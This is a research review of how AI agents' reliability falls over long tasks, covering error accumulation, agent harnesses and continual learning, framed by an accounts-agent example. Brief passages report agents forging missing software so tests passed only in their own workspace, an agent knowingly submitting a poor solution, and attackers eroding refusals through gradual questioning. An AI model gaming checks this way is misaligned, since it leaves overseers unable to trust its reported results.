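*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a task that meets the formula's conditions unusually well. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next, and one error made the answer wrong. At 99% accuracy per call, 14% of runs would give the right answer. The model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which implies about 99.75%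 accuracy per call.

Even here, the errors were neither constant nor independent. Another 71 runs, including some the researchers aborted during development, produced no answer, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven of the longer failed runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. If errors cluster like this, a developer who finds the cause can remove many of them at once, a possibility the formula leaves out.

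### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem of counting steps by measuring tasks in minutes of skilled human work. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, many of them in software, and given the same tasks to agents. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, however far it has got. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays, and its 50% horizon, T, is its half-life:

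success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

This explains how an agent can manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour task made up of two eight-hour ones. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The half-life model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when a customer wants more reliability. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports lower 80% horizons, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons.

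Ord took the model's rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the hour-and-a-half tasks, so they should have completed about 6% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the data may simply have combined people of different ability.

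In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, said that his constant rate was probably wrong. A reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. It adds one number, k, to the formula:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, with most values near 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models failed less at every point in a task, but their k was almost the same as that of older models.

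That pattern suggests that developers have been reducing errors without giving agents whatever makes people so much steadier once a task is under way. But the evidence is thin, because estimates for single models are noisy and successive models differ in their training as well as their size.

A lower k means an agent completes more of the very long tasks but has a much shorter 99% horizon. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. If k is 1, it completes about 6% of forty-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes. If k is 0.6, it completes about 20% of forty-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon is only about half a minute. With the human value of 0.37, the 99% horizon would be less than half a second, which is absurd, so the curve deserves little trust this far from the middle. Ord notes that a different curve fits METR's data slightly better and gives 99% horizons twenty times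 longer. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

A falling failure rate also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets better as it works. Suppose half of its tasks are easy, with an accuracy of 99.9% per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is 99%, which in the basic formula gives a 5% success rate on 300-step tasks. But the agent would complete 74% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 37% overall. Its failure rate falls only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

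Agents' performance falls more steeply with task length in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs that take at least two hours. On document processing, it fell from 0.74 to 0.71. No single failure rate per minute of human working time can describe both, and a half-life measured on software tasks may poorly predict how reliable an agent will be at bookkeeping.

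### Keeping a running total

The formula treats accuracy per step as fixed. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the model only has to carry out instructions. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words are "river" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and then 25.

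They used two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They told the models to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

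Larger models lasted more turns, and the gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased. Four sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Still, this is good evidence for scale, because the larger models' advantage could not have come from knowing more or planning better. Asking a smaller model several times and taking the majority answer didn't produce the same improvement.

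The models also became less accurate as the turns went by, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented histories, some with errors and some without, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and several with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. Larger models had therefore largely overcome the problem of long contexts, at least for 100 turns of this task.

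The more errors Sinha and colleagues put into the history, the less accurate the models became, even the largest ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. After a column of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at predicting likely continuations, so there is no reason to expect size alone to help.

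The Qwen3 models did better in a mode, developed with RL, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever came before, because it rewards correct answers. They also suggest that the model may have approached each turn afresh, because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. In the transcripts they inspected, the reasoning never referred back to earlier answers.

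This is evidence against the claim that larger pretraining alone will make agents reliable. It fits the moderate case for scale, which includes RL and extra computation when the model is used. It does not support the case for learning from use, since the improvement came from training before release, without customers.

How much of its earlier reasoning an agent should keep seems to depend on the task. In the running-total test, models did well when the software discarded their earlier reasoning. But Pai and Xian found that their model's success collapsed when the software stopped returning its past reasoning to it. Sinha and colleagues also reduced self-conditioning in non-reasoning models by showing them only the latest few turns. This works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent that does accounts has to remember earlier months. Another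 way to keep errors from building up is to split a job into small, separate pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle this way and found a very stable error rate per step.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025, and all four developers have since released newer models. The difference between six words and hundreds matters more than the ranking, because it shows that much smaller models with reasoning did far better on this task than a trillion-weight model without it.

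Architecture may also matter. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with a newer mechanism for long contexts, outperformed larger models that use only standard attention.

### Larger models and longer ledgers

Newer work on the same sizes of Qwen3 confirms that size helps, but not with every part of a task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the models 400 ledger records, one at a time, with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to write its position in the sequence, add two figures and report whether the record's code had appeared before, much as a bookkeeper checks for duplicate invoices.

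Late in the run, the model with 8 billion weights began making duplicate errors at about 8 times the rate of the 14-billion model and 28 times the rate of the 32-billion one. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Size helped less with numbering the records. The 8-billion and 14-billion models never lost count, but the 32-billion model did in 2 of its 20 runs, which Serval had predicted would not happen. The largest model also tended to fail early or not at all. Five of its runs had an error of some kind within the first 25 steps, and six had none in all 400.

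Serval then changed one number in the 8-billion-parameter model's history, making the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model added one correctly each time. A wrong opening balance carries through a ledger in the same way. When Serval repeated the correct count before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

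Self-conditioning also can't explain every late error. Serval looked separately at steps with no earlier mistake in the run and found that duplicate errors still became more common after step 200. This evidence is tentative, because there were only five such late errors on each of the two computers Serval used, but it suggests that an agent may lose track of old invoices even when it has made no earlier mistakes.

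Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, tested newer models on much longer documents. The models worked through each file line by line and wrote out a corrected or transformed version. The tasks were doing sums, sorting lists of identifiers, replacing codes with words from a dictionary, and rearranging tables. Willette and colleagues varied the difficulty of each line, the file's format and its length. Input and output together ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, split about evenly. The seven models that completed the full test each worked on 1,440 documents.

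Averaged over these models, the share of correct items was 62.8% lower at the longest length than at the shortest. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion weights, fell from 88.3% to 44.1%. At the longest length, its average accuracy was only three percentage points higher than that of the smaller one, which has 35 billion weights.

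Counting only documents without a mistake changes the comparison, since the larger Qwen model completed 11 of 240 and the smaller one 2. Though small, these numbers would matter more than the average to a customer who needs a file with no errors. They also show how badly the assumption of independent errors can fail. Each document contained hundreds or thousands of items, so a model with an independent 44% chance of getting each one right would almost certainly have completed none. The larger model's accuracy varied by task, from 95.2% on sums to 23.3% on sorting and 17.0% on tables. An average over such different tasks can conceal a real advantage of size on some of them.

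Many of the errors occurred because the model lost its place in the file. For example, it would correctly sort a list from the wrong line. Removing the line numbers cut accuracy by about two-thirds on both sorting and dictionary lookup. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because without line numbers, one missing line puts every later answer in the wrong position.

Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting where a model had no off switch. Reasoning was the remedy that had worked for the running total, so their results provide little evidence about how reasoning agents would do. They also left out closed models, which often refused the task or stopped early in pilot runs. The small gap between the two Qwen models is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will fix every problem, but it is a single comparison under conditions that many customers would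 never use.

### What artificial ledgers leave out

Artificial tasks have a great advantage over real ones, because researchers know the right answer at every step and can change one thing at a time. They could never have worked out from a company's actual books whether a model was becoming less accurate because of its past mistakes or because of the length of the task. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since an accounts agent can leave the adding to a spreadsheet, although it still has to put the right figures in the right cells month after month.

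Similar failures appear in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failed runs from three agent tests and estimated how often the agent had kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. This described 20% of the failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The estimates are rough because it is often hard to tell whether a single step was wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that problems specific to long tasks caused most failures in extended data analysis, from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for the worst-affected model. The most common such problem was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result.

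The newest models still get worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate 3D scenes in which one event has to lead to the next. On one set of 13-step scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score was about a fifth of its score on short scenes. Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it used another coding tool, Codex CLI, so the decline didn't depend on the model alone.

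The most serious limitation of the injected-error experiments is that their tasks exist only in the text, so when Sinha and colleagues replaced a wrong history with a correct one, nothing outside the history remained wrong. But if an accounts agent posts a payment to the wrong account, the entry stays in the ledger even if someone corrects the agent's notes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had two newer models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, continue from 319 saved situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. When they kept the mistake in the history and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note contained nothing useful. In another version, they rewrote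 the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along, while the wrong value remained in place. This reduced the score from 50% to 44%, even though the models could read the right value.

The false history may have made the models think the entry needed no more work. Pakhomov and colleagues can't be sure, because the note and the rewritten history also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them. But their result limits the lesson from the running total, because removing old mistakes from an agent's context can help it avoid new ones but can also remove the only sign that something still needs fixing.

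These situations came from a larger set of runs in which agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those, at least one value was wrong even though the system had confirmed the entry. The confirmation meant only that the system had saved the value, so an accounts agent would get the same confirmation for a bad estimate of the contractor's bill, even if it copied and added accurately.

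## Experiments on the software around the model

A developer can add a check to an agent's harness, the software around the model, to stop the agent from assuming that saved work is correct. This doesn't require retraining the model. If a better harness were enough to make agents reliable, developers would need neither larger models nor records of customers' work. Researchers can test whether it is enough by changing the harness while keeping the model fixed.

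### Closing the May accounts

When the accounts agent starts work on May's accounts, the harness first assembles the model's context from its instructions, a list of tools, the month's bank records and notes from earlier months. It has to leave out most of the ledger, so a poor selection can leave out February's estimate before the model even starts.

The model only produces text. When it writes a request to open the contractor's bill, the harness fetches the file and adds the contents to the context. The model reads $14,000 on the bill, requests February's entry, finds $9,000 and works out that its estimate left out materials. After a few hundred such exchanges the context is nearly full, and the harness has the model replace the older part with a summary. If the summary records only that the bill has arrived, the agent loses the reason its estimate was too low. A notes file is safer because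 the model writes that reason down, and the harness adds the note to the context when the next estimate is due.

The harness can also split the work. It might start a second copy of the model with an empty context, give it only the payroll records, and pass only the totals back to the first copy. Before an entry is posted, the harness can use ordinary code to check that debits equal credits and that the same invoice isn't already in the ledger. If a check fails, the harness returns an error message and lets the model try again, up to some limit. These checks don't catch bad estimates.

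### Plain harnesses against commercial ones

METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose harnesses, and sceptics have asked whether commercial coding products would do better. In ReAct, the simpler of the two, the model takes an action, receives the result and then generates the next action. Before every action, Triframe makes one call to the model for a strategy, several for possible actions and more to rate those actions, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has tuned its product to its own models.

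In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see how much chance could explain, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

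METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. The transcripts suggest a different reason why the commercial products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes as they happen.

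METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work better with Codex. It also thinks small changes to how it ran the two products, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately. Given the test results, the products are unlikely to give these two models a large advantage, but they could give a modest one.

### A leaderboard with much larger effects

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, reached a very different conclusion. They used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost and runs models in more than one harness. In the most extreme cases, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch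 could cut costs as much as two years of progress in models. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that LATS, an early harness, improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the model or the harness explained more of the variation in scores. They started with a statistical model that controlled for benchmark and cost, then added the identity of either the AI model or the harness. Adding the harness improved the fit more. However, controlling for cost may understate what models contribute, because larger models usually cost more to run and part of their advantage can be attributed to cost instead. Most of the specialised harnesses also appeared on only one benchmark, and the researchers warn that they may not work as well elsewhere.

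The benefit also depended on the model. On GAIA, the test of general assistants, a specialised harness made some models cheaper and more accurate but others worse. A model that beat another in one harness had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the other.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent, given the code and data behind a scientific paper, can rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the leaderboard's own team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard harness for this test. Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Code did far better, and when the team checked, Opus 4.5 scored 78% with it. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected the marking of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible to complete. Only the first rise, of 36 points, came from changing the harness.

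| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

Opus 4.1 was the best of these four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4 doesn't fit either explanation well, because it is older than the 4.5 series and was the weakest of the four in CORE-Agent, yet it scored 14 points higher in Claude Code.

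### Why the comparisons disagree

The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. METR had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so it compared each commercial product with a harness that already suited the model. The leaderboard's team had used one harness for every model, assuming the choice would not matter much for any of them. A good harness will look much better when compared with one that fits the model badly. Gundlach and colleagues say that many of the harnesses they assessed would have looked amazing compared with a baseline without tools.

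The tests also measured different things. A harness can halve the number of tokens an agent uses on a task without changing whether the agent completes it, and this would hardly show in a time horizon. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks in one harness, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in another, using 2.6 million.

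Dan and colleagues also found that the model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the harness only 0.3%, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the harness explained more than the model. The task explained 32%, and most of the rest was unexplained. Two of the three models Dan and colleagues tested solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could barely improve their results. Such percentages depend on which models and harnesses researchers include, so adding a very weak model would have increased the model's share, and adding a harness without tools would have increased the harness's. A company therefore can't use either study's figures to predict what it would gain by switching models or harnesses.

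Harnesses can also change how an agent fails. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had its own typical failures with both models. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to idle until time ran out, while in OpenHands they tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns. Fixing one of these faults might help every model that uses the harness.

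The work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is closer to half a year of bookkeeping, because the agent handles a chain of requests on a single codebase and each request starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind. Four models attempted 58 chains in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent and again in three other harnesses. Depending on the model and harness, 67% to 90% of the chains had the same outcome as in mini-swe-agent. When a model failed a chain in both mini-swe-agent and another harness, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases, so some requests are evidently hard in any harness. A different outcome in 10% to 33% of chains would still matter to a customer, although some of these outcomes would probably have changed on a second run in the same harness.

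### When notes don't help

Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of adding only a notepad to a harness. They ran each of ten models on every task three times in ReAct and three times in a version that let the model write notes and showed it all of them on every turn. This gave 23,392 completed runs. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notepad didn't raise any model's average score. They report that it hurt six models and made little difference to the other four. The largest losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights.

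The count of six harmed models is less reliable than it seems, because the paper classes a loss of about 0.03 as harm for two models but as neutral for another. The losses of 0.06 or more, which occurred in four models, are stronger evidence of harm.

This result differs from that of YC-Bench, the start-up simulation in which scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. YC-Bench deleted older turns, whereas ReAct already showed the model its conversation so far, so the notes probably repeated much of it. Writing them also used up steps and tokens, which Khanal and colleagues had limited. An accounts agent that works from January to June is closer to the YC-Bench case, because its early conversations will have dropped out of its context well before June.

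The same runs show that testing models on short tasks is a poor way to choose one for long tasks. In ReAct, GLM-4.5 Air completed 94.9% of the tasks that take a person up to five minutes, more than any other model. On tasks of two hours or more, it completed 66.7% and ranked fourth. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B performed similarly on the short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but on the longest ones Llama completed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%.

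### Splitting the task

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They calculate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's completion rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. They did not test this, and their calculation doesn't account for the agent having to get every piece right. If a two-hour task is split into 24 five-minute pieces, each with an independent 92.9% chance of success, the agent would complete all 24 only 17% of the time (0.929^24), so splitting alone would make it far worse.

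Splitting is much more useful if something checks each piece before the next begins. If the check catches every failed piece and the agent gets one fresh attempt at it, a piece fails only when both attempts fail. That happens about 0.5% of the time (0.071²), so the agent completes the whole task 89% of the time. The improvement comes from checking and retrying, and splitting makes retries quick because the agent repeats only a five-minute piece.

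Real checks are rarely perfect. MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, uses votes instead of checks. It solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

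MAKER gives every move to a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not reason before answering. Each call receives the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. The harness collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer has probability p of being right, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

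1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of making every move correctly. Requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The experiment used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer puzzles would need few extra votes.

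Voting doesn't work if the model keeps making the same mistake. The researchers had noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often confused, so MAKER discarded them and asked the model again. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER is strong evidence that a cheap model can carry out a very long task without more training or any experience with customers. But few tasks suit the method as well as this puzzle does. Someone has to know the steps in advance, and here the prompt included the strategy. Each step must also require little information, and the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The harness also has to compare the answers before acting on any of them. Ordinary software can often do such tasks already, and the researchers acknowledge that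 a program could solve this puzzle. They report promising early results from a version that splits up the task itself, but only for multiplying large numbers.

Much of the work on the half-year accounts would qualify, including matching payments to invoices. The contractor's bill would not, because in February every copy of the model has the same incomplete records, and they could all vote for $9,000.

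### Whether better models still need harnesses

Developers increasingly train models to do things that harnesses used to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors among these. If this continues, a harness might shrink to a simple loop with access to a command line.

The programming tests by Dan and colleagues offer some support for this. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with mini-swe-agent and 97.7% with OpenCode. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, depended much more on the harness, and its best and worst scores were 7.5 percentage points apart. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, while Inkling solved between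 21 and 32, so the stronger models' scores were not stable only because they had solved nearly every task. METR's result for Opus 4.5 is consistent with this, since Claude Code did no better than a plain loop.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found the opposite on harder tasks, despite having predicted beforehand that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: ReAct, one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a complete plan before acting. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst harness.

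| Model | Gap on easier tasks | Gap on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The first three are Anthropic's models, from least to most capable. On the easier tasks, the gap was smaller for the more capable of these models, as Starace had predicted. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all. It solved 56% of them in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Agents also recovered from errors more often in the structured harnesses. When a tool call failed during a harder task, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% with a planner, actor and rater, and 51% with a plan written in advance, averaged over the five models.

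The 28-point gap may overstate how much the harness matters. It leaves out runs that hit a technical fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. And Starace turned reasoning off for every model, which may have left more for the harness to do. Even so, the experiment undermines the assumption that harnesses will matter less with each new model.

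Better models may become more dependent on a particular harness. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude by RL inside Claude Code and adjust both together, much as Cursor has trained a coding model inside its own harness. They can't show that this explains Claude Code's good results. They expect harnesses to remain important or become more so, but call the question speculative.

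A more capable model also can't replace every part of a harness. It may write better notes, but while its weights stay frozen, something outside the model has to store those notes from January to June. It also needs checks that it can't alter. Dan and colleagues found that when agents couldn't download software they needed, some forged it, including agents running Opus 5, the model with the highest score in their tests (99.4%). The forgeries passed when the marking program ran in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean copy. Similarly, an accounts agent that could edit the bank records could make any month balance, so the company would have to keep those records where the agent can't change them.

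## Experiments with systems that keep learning

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three places where an agent can store what it learns: the context of the current session, an outside store such as a notes file, and the model's weights. Commercial products already use the first two for this purpose, but changing the weights after release is still mostly a research topic.

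Researchers have experimented with all three, but the experiments don't all measure the same thing. An agent can recall that the contractor charged $14,000 and still estimate June's work badly. To support the case for learning from use, an experiment has to show that delayed feedback about how earlier decisions turned out improves an agent's later ones, but most experiments so far show something easier.

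### Why a released model is hard to update

Training a model on facts about one contractor changes weights that the model also uses for payroll, tax and ordinary English. If the new data contain no payroll examples, nothing in the training corrects the damage to the model's payroll skills. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

Testing for forgetting after one small update reveals little about the effect of a year of such updates, as a rough calculation shows. If earlier training left the old skills at their best, a slight change of weights in any direction barely hurts them. An update of size δ then improves the new task by about gδ and worsens the old ones by about hδ²/2, where g and h depend on the tasks. An update a tenth as large produces a tenth of the gain and a hundredth of the damage, but ten such updates in the same direction add up to the original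 one, with all of its damage. For the same reason, if one training method causes less forgetting than others, the model may simply have learned less.

Real work also supplies few examples, which is a serious problem if an agent needs thousands of six-month attempts to learn one habit from the final result. Developers also cannot repeat the same work from the same starting point. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a study that trained agents to use phones, reports that a complete reset took several minutes. The researchers usually just returned to the home screen, which let old files and clipboard contents carry over into the next attempt. They still reset the phones completely from time to time, because these leftovers could make some tasks trivial, but they had no way to take back a post on social media.

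In *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Shivam describes a partial remedy. Google's Dream-RSI records the decisions an agent made while searching for a solution and their results, then tests new search strategies against that record without running the agent again. A company could replay February's estimate this way, because the contractor would have charged $14,000 whatever the agent had guessed. It couldn't replay a decision to ask the contractor for an early bill, because it has no record of how the contractor would have answered.

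Models can also learn from bad feedback, or learn something unintended from good feedback. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite a case in which fine-tuning models on specific kinds of misbehaviour made them misbehave much more broadly. These side effects came from training by developers, but a system that never stops learning has more opportunities to pick them up. Attackers could also cause them on purpose, for example by asking a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weakens a system's refusals. A supplier who complained about every query from an accounts agent might unintentionally train it to stop asking.

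### Notes that carry over

Notes can't erase old skills from the agent's weights, and a person can read, correct or delete the notes. Their weakness is that the agent has to decide what to write down.

*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post, discusses Continual-ARC, an experiment that scores an agent's decisions about what to keep. The agent solves small grid puzzles, each of which disappears for a while and then returns with a new input. The agent can reuse a saved method on the new input, but not a saved answer. It loses one point for each demonstration or wrong answer, and all 16 points of its budget if it fails.

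The researchers tested three harnesses with the model GPT-6 Luna. When the agents chose what to keep, their notes saved almost nothing. One harness loaded its saved skills on nearly all of the 175 returns, but the skills contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the cost that learning could have removed.

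The model could evidently write a useful note and use it later, but it didn't work out on its own which notes would be useful. For the half-year accounts, someone might have to tell the agent to record each estimate next to the eventual bill, along with the reason they differed. But Continual-ARC gives immediate feedback, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find that reason three months later.

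The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* covers AgenticSTS, a project in which an agent plays a card game that takes hundreds of decisions per game. The harness builds a new prompt for every decision and never includes the past conversation. Each prompt has five parts: fixed instructions, the actions currently allowed, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier games, and a library of tactics for recurring situations.

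Without these memory layers the agent won three games out of ten, and with the library of tactics it won six. Even if the library did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The agent also won six when people had written the tactics by hand, so the improvement didn't depend on learning. The effect of memory between games is more relevant. Agents that kept learning from one game to the next reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those that didn't reached only levels 2 to 4. The learning agents improved even though they found out each result only after hundreds of decisions. However, the sample is tiny, and they could start a new game whenever they lost.

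Experience might also make an agent faster without making its final work better. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of experience. An agent does a series of research tasks, either keeping its conversation, files and results from earlier tasks or starting each task in an empty workspace. The model, time limit and scoring stay the same, so a consistent difference should come from what the agent carried over. The comparison leaves out the first task, when the agent has no history. To tell whether experience improves the final work or only the speed, researchers would have to compare the agents partway through each task as well as at the deadline.

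A more elaborate memory may not lead to better decisions either. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents that keep learning, includes a recall test called LongMemEval, which uses past conversations that run to about 115,000 tokens over many sessions. An agent could remember every detail of them and still repeat its mistakes, so a recall test can't show whether a more elaborate memory improves decisions.

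### Practice in keeping notes

If models choose their notes badly, developers can train them to choose better. Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026) propose a method called "Connect the Dots", in which the agent alternates between solving a task and revising the context it will take into the next one. Reinforcement learning covers the whole sequence, so the agent can be rewarded for writing a note that helps it succeed at a much later task.

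*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* trained agents across several attempts at a task instead of one. The agents learned to explore early and reflect on the feedback. They then adapted to new feedback through their context, without changing their weights.

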